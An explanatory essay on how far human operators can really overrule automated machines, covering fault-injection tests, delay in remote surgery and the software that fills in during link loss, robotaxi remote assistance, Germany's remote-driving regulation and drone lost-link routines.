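The most direct way to test whether an operator can overrule a machine is to make the machine go wrong. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (2025) fed false navigation data to student pilots while leaving the view outside the simulated aircraft unchanged. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated car headed for a collision with a motorcycle without warning in every automated trial. The motorcycle's position varied so that drivers couldn't learn where to look.

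Both are good models for designing a fault. But the second experiment also warned drivers that the automation might cause collisions, and a fault in every trial would have kept them alert. To learn how operators perform on an ordinary day, an assessor would need to make faults rare:

1. Choose faults that the system could plausibly produce, such as a missed obstacle, a wrong target or a drifting position estimate. Include some that look normal at first.
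2. Run each fault in a simulator with nobody at the controls to find out when the harm occurs. Work back from there to the decision deadline.
3. Insert the faults without warning into long periods of normal work, at both the typical delay and the longest delay the system permits. Use a simulator or a safe test site for any that could hurt someone.
4. Record when each fault begins, when it appears on the screen, when the operator first reacts, when the operator gives a correct command, when that command arrives, and what the machine does next.
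5. Count the times the operator overrules the machine when nothing is wrong.

The last step is necessary because an operator who constantly took over would catch every fault but make the automation useless. Three of the 12 people in Hofland's experiment took over at least once when the plan was correct.

The results should show where the attempts to overrule the machine fail. Here is an invented example with 100 faults:

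| Stage reached | Faults |
|---|---|
| The operator noticed the fault | 90 |
| The operator gave a correct command | 80 |
| The command arrived before the deadline | 55 |
| The machine obeyed and the harm didn't occur | 50 |

The operators detected 90 percent of the faults but prevented the harm in only half of them. Better alerts could prevent harm from some of the 10 faults that nobody noticed, but the most common failure was a correct command that arrived too late, which happened 25 times. In the last five cases, the command failed at the machine, perhaps because a blending rule canceled it or because the automation resumed its own plan when the operator's hand stopped moving.

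Testing whether operators stop rare faults takes many runs. Even if operators stopped all of 60 planted faults, their true failure rate could still be about 1 in 20. At one fault in every 20 runs, planting 60 faults would take 1,200 runs. Planting a fault in every run would give a result sooner, but the operators would expect faults. An assessor could run some tests each way and compare the results to estimate how much that expectation helps.

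### A stop button that works too late

Suppose an onboard system is moving a robot arm at 10 centimeters per second. It fails to detect a glass bottle 25 centimeters away and turns the arm toward it. The operator has a stop button, and the arm travels at most 1 centimeter after receiving the stop command. The picture takes 0.3 seconds to reach the operator, and the command takes 0.2 seconds to get back. The operator needs 1.5 seconds to realize that the arm is going the wrong way and another 0.7 seconds to decide and press the button.

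| Time after the arm turns | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.3 s | The turn appears on the screen |
| 1.8 s | The operator realizes that something is wrong |
| 2.4 s | Deadline for the stop command to arrive |
| 2.5 s | The operator presses the button as the arm hits the bottle |
| 2.7 s | The stop command arrives |

When the operator presses the button, the screen still shows the arm 3 centimeters short of the bottle, so the operator could briefly believe that the stop came in time.

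An inspector who checked only whether the button stops the arm would find no fault. With no delay, the same operator would have stopped the arm 2 centimeters short of the bottle. A display of the planned path could also let the operator stop the arm in time over the slow link. If the operator recognized the mistake one second sooner because of the display, the command would arrive at 1.7 seconds and the arm would stop 7 centimeters from the bottle.

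## Remote surgery

Unlike the operator of that robot arm, a remote surgeon usually has colleagues standing next to the patient. On October 25, 2026, Vipul Patel used a console in Celebration, Florida, to remove the prostate of a patient in a hospital 35 miles away. According to ABC News' *Doctor performs surgery on patient at hospital 35 miles away using robotics* (2026), it was the first operation of its kind between two US hospitals, and a qualified surgeon was in the room with the patient.

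### What the robots do now

In August 2026, two Filipino surgeons in Shanghai operated on a patient in Quezon City while a local team stood by, as Xinhua's *Filipino surgeons perform Philippine 1st telesurgery in China's Shanghai* (2026) reports. On November 20, a surgeon in Wuhan operated on a patient in Athens, more than 8,000 kilometers away. Alberto Breda regularly operates from Barcelona on patients in the Canary Islands with a delay below 35 milliseconds, according to Bradbury's *The Future of Robotic Surgery* (2026).

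Most clinical systems still only transmit the surgeon's movements, usually after scaling them down and filtering out hand tremor. None of the accounts of these operations mentions a robot adding motion of its own. In the Wuhan demonstration, the surgeon watched a screen and moved the handles, and the robot's arms carried out the commands (李, 2026, *医生在武汉、患者在雅典，跨洲际隔空手术取得成功*). The twin used in Qingdao changed the surgeon's picture but not the commands. Some spinal robots are an exception, because they move a drill guide into a position the surgeon has planned.

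The best clinical evidence comes from a Chinese trial that randomly assigned 72 patients at five hospitals to remote or local robotic surgery on the prostate or kidney. The remote surgeons were 1,000 to 2,800 kilometers away. Remote surgery was "noninferior" to local surgery, meaning any shortfall was smaller than a margin set in advance. HealthDay's *telesurgery feasible for urological robotic operations* (2026) gives a difference of 0.02 in the probability of success.

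Medical Dialogues' *Telesurgery Matches Local Robotic Surgery Outcomes in Urological Procedures* reports average round-trip network delays of 20.1 to 47.5 milliseconds and no major system failures. Because there were only about 36 remote operations, the true rate of major system failures could still be as high as 8 percent. Scientists quoted by Medical Brief cautioned that the findings don't yet show that remote surgery is as safe as local surgery in routine practice.

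On a link this fast, the surgeon can make in time almost every decision that a surgeon at a console in the same room could. A surgeon needs several tenths of a second to respond to unexpected bleeding, so another 0.05 seconds makes little difference. The robot adds delay too, but it also does so in local robotic surgery.

When the link fails, telesurgical systems typically halt the robot, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effects of Network Quality of Service* (Zhang, Roodabeh and Alemzadeh, 2026). Control then passes to the people at the bedside, who are the only ones able to help the patient. An assessor should therefore time how long the local surgeon takes to reach a second console or detach the robot and continue by hand. Assessors can't learn this from a trial without major failures.

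### Why the delay limits disagree

Barba, Stramiello and colleagues (2022), in *Remote telesurgery in humans*, found eight published studies covering 73 operations, one of them on a cadaver. Six of the studies reported delays, which ranged from 28 to 280 milliseconds. The longest delay occurred over only 15 kilometers, on a 5G network, while the transatlantic gallbladder operation of 2001 had a delay of 155 milliseconds.

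Their review and the one in Zhang's paper cite findings that are hard to turn into a single limit:

| Delay | Reported effect |
|---|---|
| 50 ms | Some impairment |
| Up to 100 ms | Performance generally preserved |
| 135 ms | Some impairment |
| Above 200 ms | Surgeons have to slow down to avoid overshooting |
| Above 300 ms | Significantly longer times and more errors |
| 450–900 ms | Surgeons still removed a kidney from a pig |
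| Above about 700 ms | Surgery may not be feasible |

Stephen Bartlett, a transplant surgeon at the University of Illinois Chicago (UIC), calls the often-quoted limit of 150 milliseconds on delay "just conjecture". His team had surgeons operate on cadavers over a link between Bethesda, Maryland, and Chicago. The robot added 50 milliseconds of delay and the fiber-optic round trip added 28. The team added another 300 to imitate a satellite link, for a total of 378. UIC reports that the surgeons still operated safely. But a cadaver doesn't bleed or breathe, so the experiment was a better test of skilled movement than of responses to emergencies.

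Studies also define delay differently. UIC defines it as the time from the surgeon's hand movement to the robot's action, yet its total includes a network round trip. Other studies delay only the video or only the commands. Barba and colleagues add that most publications give an average delay without reporting how much it varied during the operation.

A single experiment can support several limits on delay. Zhang and colleagues delayed the commands, but not the video, while 15 engineering students moved pegs with a simulated surgical robot.

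| Average delay | Time per peg | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 ms | 22.1 s | 99.6% |
| 100 ms | 27.1 s | 95.6% |
| 300 ms | 34.1 s | 92.2% |
| 500 ms | 47.9 s | 92.2% |

Someone has to choose the task, the surgeons and the acceptable rate of harm before a delay limit means much. Basing the limit on the first slowdown that was significant by the paper's strict standard would put it between 100 and 300 milliseconds. Requiring 95 percent success would put it at 100, while accepting 90 percent could allow 500. Collisions rose from 5 in 267 transfers at normal delay to 26 in 90 at 500 milliseconds.

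### Software that fills in for the surgeon

Roodabeh and Alemzadeh's *Activity-Aware Recovery from Network Communication Loss in Teleoperated Robotic Surgery* (2026) presents software for links that lose commands altogether. The software runs on the patient's side and has two ways of keeping the robot moving.

During short signal losses, a transformer (a neural network that finds patterns in sequences) predicts the surgeon's next commands. It uses the last second of video and robot motion, and an estimate of which basic movement the surgeon is making, such as reaching for a peg or grasping it.

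If no command arrives for 2 seconds, the software switches to dynamic movement primitives, which are motion patterns learned from demonstrations that it adapts to a new start and target. It runs them in sequence to finish moving the current peg. The robot then stops until the surgeon resets it.

The software also has to distinguish missing commands from late ones. It treats a command as missing if it doesn't arrive within the median gap between recent commands plus a margin. The margin is smaller after a large movement, because losing part of a fast movement throws the instrument farther off course.

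Roodabeh and Alemzadeh tested this by deleting commands from recordings and measuring how far the resulting path strayed from the operator's original path. One set of recordings contained 48 trials by eight people using a da Vinci robot, and the other contained 15 trials by two researchers using a robot called Raven.

With no recovery, losing 50 percent of commands produced deviations of up to nearly 26 millimeters. A Kalman filter, which extrapolates from the instrument's current motion, still left errors of 6 to 11.7 millimeters in the longer movements. The transformer kept the error below 4.5 millimeters at 50 percent loss and below 2 millimeters at losses of 5, 10 and 25 percent.

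In a separate test of the timer, with 25 percent loss and an average added delay of 50 milliseconds, the deviation was 3.62 millimeters, compared with 8.09 for the best of three simpler timers. The paper's abstract gives the 3.62 figure for 50 percent loss, but the test used 25 percent.

The last test cut the link completely at random points. These are the average deviations in millimeters for the da Vinci recordings:

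| Movement | Transformer only | Stored patterns only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach for the peg | 9.7 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Grasp it | 6.8 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| Lift it off its pole | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Carry it to the new pole | 3.2 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Release it | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Withdraw the gripper | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

The combination improved accuracy by "up to 60%" over the transformer alone and by 11 to 37 percent over the stored patterns alone. Results with the Raven recordings were similar, except that the combination was no better than the stored patterns for lifting the peg.

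A 4-millimeter error could make a gripper drop a peg or tear tissue, and the tests didn't count completed transfers. The scoring also matched corresponding points on the two paths regardless of timing, so it didn't penalize a robot for reaching the right place a second late. No surgeon used the system live, and a recording can't show what happens after the robot does something the person didn't do. The results show that software can reproduce a familiar movement fairly closely, but they are weak evidence that it could safely take over during an operation.

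### When there is no command left to estimate

When individual commands are lost on a working link, the software estimates the movement the surgeon's hand has already made. The console's log can later show how accurate the estimate was.

In a complete outage, the surgeon soon notices and stops. Some of the students in Zhang's experiment made small movements to find out whether the link had come back. Once the surgeon has stopped, there is no real command to estimate, so the software predicts what the surgeon would have done if the link had been working, and the robot does it. The software therefore gains authority over the motion before the 2-second switch, perhaps within the first second.

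After the switch, the robot also begins actions that the surgeon never started. Moving one peg takes about 22 seconds, based on the paper's average durations. If the link failed just as the robot began to reach for a peg, the transformer would supply up to 2 seconds of motion and the stored patterns would supply the other 20. The blending weight β would be 1 throughout. The paper describes no way for the surgeon to regain control during those 20 seconds, even if the link recovers.

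A pegboard task has only one sensible way to finish, but during an operation a surgeon might abandon a stitch because the tissue is tearing or a vessel has started to bleed. If the software finishes the stitch anyway, it has made a surgical decision, no matter how accurately it moves the needle.

Wang and colleagues used a digital twin that replayed only movements the operator had made, but they also suggest letting the robot move by itself during outages. The software would then have to reconcile what the robot did with what the operator had meant to do.

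### Moving tissue and assisted stitches

Delay compensation can also predict the patient's motion. If breathing moves an organ 10 millimeters either side of its resting position every 4 seconds, the organ moves at up to 16 millimeters per second. A robot following it 0.1 seconds late would be up to 1.6 millimeters off, and with UIC's delay of 0.378 seconds, the error would approach 6 millimeters. To cancel this error, Xu, Liu and colleagues trained three kinds of model to predict tissue position one full delay ahead, in *Learning-Based Prediction of Soft-Tissue Motion for Latency Compensation in Teleoperation*. A temporal convolutional network, which looks for patterns over several time scales, performed best on complex motion. Such a system doesn't have to guess what the surgeon wants, but it adds motion that the surgeon didn't command.

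In *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (2025), Hu, Xu and colleagues blended the surgeon's predicted target with the robot's own. Nine people, including one neurosurgeon, stitched artificial tissue with a 50-millisecond delay. The seven novices' average time for four stitches fell from 892 to 653 seconds, and the needle's average angular error fell from 29 to 7 degrees.

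The software recognized the current step of the stitch correctly only about 65 percent of the time. But β depended on how reliably the cameras tracked the robot and the tissue, so a clear view could give the robot's target a high weight even when the software had misread the step. The effect of this depended on the step. While the surgeon pushed the needle through, the robot resisted only sliding along the wound. While the surgeon pulled the needle out with the left hand, the robot's target affected the right arm in every direction, drawing it toward the next entry point.

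### Levels of autonomy

Guang-Zhong Yang and colleagues proposed a widely used scale for medical robots in *Science Robotics* in 2017. The last column, added here, shows where the methods for handling delay would fall on that scale.

| Level | What the robot does | Delay compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the surgeon's commands | Motion scaling; virtual instruments on the screen |
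| 1, assistance | Guides or restricts motion while the surgeon keeps continuous control | Hu's suturing assistance |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a task that the surgeon starts and monitors | Finishing the peg transfer, in part |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Proposes strategies for the surgeon to choose or approve | None described here |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | None described here |
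| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation alone | None described here |

The recovery software doesn't fit neatly into any one level. When it fills in single lost commands, it is close to level 0, since the surgeon is still steering. When it finishes the transfer, it performs a level 2 task, but level 2 assumes that the surgeon started the task and can step in. During an outage, the remote surgeon can do neither. Someone at the bedside could supervise instead if they can see what the robot is about to do and can stop it.

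A robot can also go from level 0 to level 2 and back within half a minute. A label with a single level would not show this, so a buyer needs to know the highest level the robot can reach and what makes it switch to that level.

### Why stopping isn't always safe

The case for letting the robot act is that freezing can also injure the patient. If the link fails while a needle is halfway through tissue, the patient's breathing keeps moving the tissue against it. If the tissue has a stiffness of 300 newtons per meter and moves 5 millimeters, it pulls on the fixed needle with 1.5 newtons with each breath. A gripper may also be holding tissue under tension, or the surgeon may have been about to close a bleeding vessel.

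Zhang's experiment offers some evidence on the other side. Outages of up to 2 seconds blocked half of all commands, and during them the robot received nothing and stood still. Each transfer took 64.3 seconds, almost three times as long as normal, but 97.7 percent succeeded. With a steady 500-millisecond delay, 92.2 percent succeeded, though the difference could easily be chance. Patients breathe and bleed, unlike the pegs in this experiment, so the result is weak evidence about stopping halfway through a stitch.

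The robot has options besides freezing or finishing. It could let its arm yield as the tissue moves, or keep a steady tension on the thread, without advancing the needle. These actions would prevent some of the harm of freezing and leave the surgical decision to the surgeon. The surgeon could also approve a response before each risky step, for example "hold this vessel closed if the link fails".

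How much the robot should do on its own also depends on who is at the bedside. If a qualified surgeon there can take over in a minute, 20 seconds of autonomous stitching is hard to justify. The case for autonomy is stronger where no surgeon is present, as on the Navy ships that UIC's research is meant to serve, but an incomplete stitch is also harder to fix there if the robot makes a mistake.

### Who answers for the robot

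Proposals published in 2026 mostly keep the surgeon in charge. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) predicts that surgeons will remain "procedural leaders", responsible for supervision, coordination and high-level decisions, even as robots begin to act autonomously. It also warns that AI advice could weaken the surgeon's authority and leave a team unsure who is in charge. It calls for clearer liability, new trial methods, reporting standards and rules for adaptive AI, which changes as it learns.

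A surgeon can be the leader in this sense and still have no influence over the robot for 20 seconds. If the surgeon is responsible for everything that happens, that includes a stitch that software finished while the link was down. This would be fair only if the surgeon knew beforehand what the robot might do and could have forbidden it. Otherwise, the responsibility belongs more with the manufacturer, which chose the 2-second limit and the actions that follow it.

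Existing telesurgery policies deal mainly with other risks. The European Association of Urology's 2025 policy sets requirements for before, during and after an operation. According to BMJ Group, an editorial published with the Chinese trial points to policies on informed consent, system safety and emergencies, and notes that the public said "not yet" to fully autonomous surgery. Software that acts only when the link fails could avoid that objection, because patients and surgeons may think of it as a safety feature.

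In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalized guidance that lets manufacturers seek advance authorization for specified changes to a device's AI. The guidance addresses how the software may change between operations, but not what it may do during one.

The FDA has long regulated devices, while state medical boards license the people who use them. This division suits a robot that only copies a surgeon's hand movements, but a robot that decides whether to finish a stitch is doing some of the work for which a surgeon needs a license, and no board examines it. The FDA authorized the clinical study that included Patel's operation, but that doesn't mean the agency has cleared remote surgery for routine use. A later study of recovery software would have to cut the link on purpose, first in operations on models and animals, and count the injuries that happen when the robot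 freezes as well as when it continues.

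## Remote driving and robotaxi assistance

A remote surgeon starts in control, but software may take over if the link fails. Software controls a robotaxi from the start, with nobody at the wheel, and a person helps remotely when the car needs it. That person may do either of two quite different jobs.

A remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car over the link, while a remote assistant answers a question or suggests a path. The car's software then decides whether and how to act on the assistant's input. Delay matters more in remote driving because every correction has to cross the link, but a remote assistant can still determine what the car does next.

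### One request, from question to motion

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its specialists can only give information or advice. Motional's reply describes a request from a robotaxi that comes across unusual traffic controls in a pickup area.

| Step | Who chooses |
|---|---|
| The car stops and requests help | Car |
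| It sends a view of the scene and a proposed plan | Car |
| The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage | Agent |
| The car checks its surroundings again and goes only if it detects no danger | Car |
| The car steers, brakes and accelerates | Car |

The agent makes one choice, which the car can reject. All seven companies say their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

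An incident in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, casts doubt on how much protection this gives. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transportation accidents, a Waymo robotaxi stopped for a school bus and sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" After another car drove past the bus, an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The robotaxi then passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still extended, which is illegal in Texas, but there was no crash.

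A car can reject advice only if the advice conflicts with something the car has detected. In its reply to Markey, Waymo mentions a video in which a robotaxi delays taking a suggested route because it has detected a cyclist about to enter that route. In Austin, the car presumably asked for help because it couldn't tell whether the signals were on, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

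The agent was never in command during that drive, but probably had authority over whether the car passed the bus, because the car would presumably have waited if the agent had answered "Yes". An assessor could check this by replaying the log with "Yes" as the answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, raises the question of whether the agent lacked a US driver's license or saw an outdated picture. Delay is an unlikely explanation, because Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its US centers and the stop arms were still out when the car moved. The concern about licenses applies mainly to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who hold Philippine licenses, and this agent was in Michigan.

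Waymo's software also had trouble with school buses. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the company recalled its vehicles in December 2025, after Texas officials said the cars had illegally passed school buses at least 19 times that school year.

Remote agents usually get involved after an emergency. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo robotaxi traveling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. An agent then called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. Waymo says remote assistance isn't designed to help avoid collisions in real time.

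### Answers that go out of date

Waymo says a remote agent's answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the agent needs to look and respond. A car moving at 10 meters per second travels 30 meters in 3 seconds. If an agent correctly says that a gap in traffic is big enough to turn through, the gap may still be too small by the time the car turns.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, designed a way of asking questions that allows for this. The name stands for latency-aware visual question answering, latency being another word for delay. The system works as follows:

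1. The car's software sends a question with a limited set of answers, such as "turn" or "stop".
2. It predicts where other vehicles could be when the answer takes effect.
3. It calculates the probability of a collision at each place the car might be at that moment.
4. It colors the dangerous places red on the operator's overhead view. As the delay grows, the red areas spread or shift.
5. When the answer arrives, the car checks that it can still carry it out, and rejects it if it is out of date.

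An answer counts as safe if

probability of no collision when the answer takes effect > 1 − λ

where λ is the risk the designer will accept. Xie and colleagues set λ at 0.3, which would allow a collision probability of almost 30 percent. That is far too high for a real road, though it may be useful for comparing methods in a simulator.

The tests covered three maneuvers in which another vehicle was on a conflicting path. A program took the operator's place and braked the car when the displayed risk exceeded 30 percent. In the comparison method, the program assessed the scene as if its decision would take effect immediately.

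| Maneuver | Delay | Collisions, delay ignored | Collisions with LAVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 200 ms | 100% | 16% |
| Merge | 400 ms | 100% | 66% |
| Right turn | 200 ms | 81% | 9% |
| Right turn | 400 ms | 97% | 73% |
| Left turn | 200 ms | 46% or 49% | 12% |
| Left turn | 400 ms | 54% | 37% |

The paper gives both figures for the first left-turn result. Its stated improvement of 4.08 times matches 49 percent.

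The method helped in every case, but much less at 400 milliseconds than at 200. Both delays are unrealistically short, because Xie and colleagues include the operator's thinking time in the delay, and a person would need much longer than 400 milliseconds to read a question and answer it. The test involved no people, so it can't show whether operators would understand the colored map or give it enough attention.

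A simpler remedy is to ask people about things that change slowly and leave the timing to the car. A closed lane will probably still be closed in five seconds, but a gap in traffic may be gone. The signals on a school bus fall in between, because the driver can switch them on just after an agent correctly says they are off. The car should rely on that answer only briefly and keep checking the bus as it moves.

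### How much the cars depend on people

Markey's office published its report on March 31, 2026. The table draws on the companies' letters, dated February 17 to March 26, and on delay figures that several companies gave his staff later in March. All delays are one-way.

| Company | Where the staff are | Reported delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | No, apart from a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder |
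| Tesla | Austin and Palo Alto | Not given | Yes, at up to 10 mph |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | Usually 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time and a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. Some of those vehicles would have been parked or charging, so the number in service per agent was lower.

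Waymo's figures also set an upper limit on how much help its cars received. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week. Over 400,000 weekly trips, that averages at most 106 seconds per trip, even if no agent was ever idle, so a person could not have driven for most of a typical trip. But if each request took 10 seconds, agents could have answered as many as ten per trip, so the figures don't show that requests were rare.

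All seven companies refused to say how often their staff intervene. Waymo argues that the number of requests would be misleading, because its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. That objection doesn't justify withholding all figures, since Waymo could instead publish the number of answers that changed what a car did.

Motional reports that the share of remote interactions prompted by unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90 percent in 2022 to about 6 percent. Motional does not disclose the total number of interactions, so these figures show that the reasons for requesting help changed, but not that requests became less frequent.

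Markey's office argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims of autonomy. Aurora replies, in effect, that its trucks don't need help to stay safe. If a specialist fails to respond, the truck is supposed to maneuver safely, such as by pulling off the freeway. Both can be right, because a vehicle may be able to stop safely without a person but still need one to continue its trip.

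But stopping can also cause harm. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) describes new rules that followed cases of robotaxis blocking first responders. A car that needs human help to get out of an ambulance's way relies on that help for safety as well as convenience, although the people at risk are outside the car.

An assessor can measure this dependence by reversing the passive-operator test described earlier. They would cut off remote assistance, first in simulation and then on a closed course, and record how many trips end early, where the cars stop and how long they stay there. They can't infer these results from the number of staff on duty.

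### When remote staff can move the car

Tesla gives its staff more control than the other companies do. They can change a car's path or destination, move it a short distance forward or backward and, as a last resort, drive it. Tesla says in its letter that they may take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, but elsewhere it says only from a standstill. The software checks the connection before granting access and limits the car's speed to 10 miles per hour.

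That limit makes delay less dangerous. A remote driver could stop a car going 10 miles per hour in just under 8 meters, assuming the same response time and brakes as in the earlier braking example. Tesla doesn't state the delay of its link, so nobody outside the company can calculate the actual distance.

Collisions can still happen at low speed. In July, Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that Tesla had filed four more crash reports with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. One was classified as a remote operator collision, but the classification doesn't show the cause. The operator may have made a mistake, had a poor view or reacted to delayed video.

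Waymo's tool for clearing a traffic lane leaves the person less to decide. A specially trained agent can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour with the steering held at a fixed angle. Waymo said in February that it had never used the tool outside training. Tesla and Waymo both describe these powers as a way to get a car out of a bad position, where a safe stop alone isn't enough.

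### What the software does when a person drives

Germany allows people to drive cars, vans, buses and trucks remotely on approved public roads under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025). The regulation took effect on December 1, 2025, and expires five years later. It caps speed at 80 kilometers per hour and makes the permitted speed depend on the delay.

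If the round-trip delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the software calculates a lower speed:

new speed = current speed × 0.2 / delay in seconds

For a vehicle traveling at 50 kilometers per hour with a delay of 0.25 seconds, the software calculates and displays a limit of 40 kilometers per hour, which keeps the distance the vehicle covers during the delay to 2.8 meters. The remote driver has to slow the vehicle to that limit.

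The car timed in Luxembourg had a round-trip delay of about 230 milliseconds, so at 50 kilometers per hour its driver would have to slow to about 43. If the delay stays above 0.2 seconds, the regulation requires the limit to be recalculated from the reduced speed. Read literally, this rule would keep lowering the limit, to about 25 after five calculations, even though the delay had not grown.

The formula is stricter than emergency braking requires. With the reaction time and brakes from the earlier braking example, a vehicle traveling at 50 kilometers per hour with a 0.2-second delay stops in 36 meters. If the delay doubles to 0.4 seconds, slowing to 48 kilometers per hour would keep the stopping distance the same, but the formula requires slowing to 25.

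A fixed distance makes more sense for steering. A vehicle that points 2 degrees away from its lane drifts about 10 centimeters sideways over 2.8 meters, whatever its speed. The regulation fixes the distance covered during the delay, so it also fixes how far the vehicle drifts before a correction can begin to arrive.

The software has several other jobs:

- An automatic emergency braking system must be on board, and a lane-keeping system too if the vehicle uses the autobahn.
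- If the link fails, the vehicle must bring itself to a stop in as safe a place as possible, without endangering others.
- If the driver leaves the seat, the vehicle must do the same. If the driver stops paying attention, it does so after an unanswered warning.
- The driver and any passengers each have an emergency button that starts the same maneuver. They decide when to stop, but the vehicle has to carry out the stop.

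A sign on the side window must identify the vehicle as remotely driven. The sign is accurate for most of a trip, but the vehicle's own software may decide what the vehicle does in a sudden emergency, and has to decide after the link fails.

The regulation also requires the screen to show the current delay, the vehicle's path and its stopping distance, including the distance covered during the delay. The screen may show the delay by drawing the vehicle's estimated position over the video, which makes it a simple predictive display.

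The vehicle has to store data from 10 seconds before an accident, near miss or link failure to 10 seconds after it. The data include delays, speed, commands sent to the vehicle and any action by its safety systems. The list doesn't include the video, so an investigator may not be able to tell what the driver saw when sending those commands.

### Who has which duties

German law divides the work of remote driving among several parties.

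| Party | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Remote driver | Counts as the vehicle's driver in law; may drive only one vehicle at a time; must follow the rules on driving and rest times |
| Vehicle's keeper, usually the company that runs it | Obtains the permits; employs, trains and checks the drivers; maintains the system; stores the data |
| Maker of the remote-driving equipment | Produces the safety and security plans and repair instructions; makes recording possible |
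| Authorities | A federal agency approves each vehicle; the competent state authority approves where it may drive |

The remote driver and the control station must be in Germany, and the keeper's insurance must cover the driver's liability. The remote operator counts as the driver while controlling the vehicle or while required to control it. It is somewhat unclear whether the operator still counts as the driver when the link fails, since the operator can't control the vehicle while its software is bringing it to a stop.

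Germany's Road Traffic Act makes supervising an autonomous car a separate legal role. It calls the person who does this the "technical supervisor" because the car can drive itself.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, according to Markey's office. Federal rules do require reports of certain crashes. California has training requirements for remote staff, according to Zoox's letter, and the new Texas rules require driverless fleets to have licenses and emergency response plans. Aurora and Waymo follow a voluntary industry guideline, and Waymo had an outside company audit its program against that guideline in 2025.

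American companies generally describe the software as the driver. Nuro calls its system the vehicle's "only driver and operator" in driverless mode. On that view, in a case like the one in Austin, the driver would be software that acted on a person's wrong answer. The company should be responsible for both the software's action and the person's answer, since it chose the software, the question and the person who would reply.

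In March, Senator Edward J. Markey's office announced that he would introduce a bill setting standards for the location and qualifications of remote staff, for delay, and for reporting. A limit on delay would probably not have prevented the Austin incident. Reporting would be more useful if companies had to disclose how often a person's answer changes what a car does, and how often that answer is wrong.

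## Remotely piloted aircraft and armed drones

Unlike a remotely driven car, an aircraft cannot stop when its link fails, so someone has to decide before the flight what it will then do on its own. For an armed drone, that decision can include whether to finish an attack.

### Landing over a satellite

The US Air Force flies large drones such as the Reaper from bases thousands of kilometers away. Beyond the range of a direct radio link, signals pass through a communications satellite about 36,000 kilometers above the equator. The trip up and back down takes about 0.24 seconds, so receiving the picture and sending a command takes at least 0.48 seconds. Video processing and relay stations add more delay. If the route uses two satellite hops each way, distance alone causes almost a second of delay.

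Delay matters little in cruising flight, where the crew sets a heading and an altitude and the autopilot holds them, but it matters much more during landing. Suppose an aircraft is 3 meters above the runway when a gust makes it sink at 2 meters per second, so it will hit the ground in 1.5 seconds. If the pilot takes 0.5 seconds to react and the round-trip delay is 1 second, the correction arrives as the wheels hit. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the correction arrives while the aircraft is still 1.8 meters above the runway.

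The Air Force's original solution was a second crew at the airfield. That crew flies the takeoff over a direct radio link, hands the aircraft to the distant crew, and takes it back for the landing. The Air Force's Global Hawk and the Army's Gray Eagle take off and land automatically instead, and later Reapers can too.

A local crew can control the landing directly because being nearby shortens the delay. Automatic landing does not shorten the delay, so the aircraft makes the fast corrections itself. The distant crew can still choose the runway and call off the approach while the aircraft is a few kilometers from it, but in the last second or two only the aircraft can respond to a gust in time.

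### What the aircraft does alone

Crews load a lost-link routine, which the aircraft starts if no commands arrive for a set time. It typically climbs or turns to recover the signal, follows a preset route, and circles at a chosen point. If the link stays down, the aircraft may land by itself or fly to where a local crew can take over. The crew has to update the route during the flight, because a path that was clear at takeoff may later cross bad weather or other traffic.

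The crash of a US Customs and Border Protection Predator B near Nogales, Arizona, on April 25, 2006, shows what such a routine can leave out. The aircraft was flying along the Mexican border at night. According to the NTSB's accident report, the ground station had two nearly identical consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera operator. When the pilot's console locked up, he switched control to the other one.

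On the pilot's console, a lever controlled the engine's fuel supply. The same lever on the second console adjusted the camera's iris, but it controlled the fuel once that console began flying the aircraft. The checklist required the pilot to match the levers before switching consoles, but he didn't. The second console's lever was in a position that cut off the fuel, and the engine stopped.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing altitude but didn't know why. He shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link routine, which was to climb and fly a preset course. Without engine power, it couldn't climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, the crew could not restore contact, and the aircraft crashed without hurting anyone.

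The NTSB blamed the skipped checklist and the absence of an instructor who should have been in the control station. It also criticized the failure to fix repeated console lockups.

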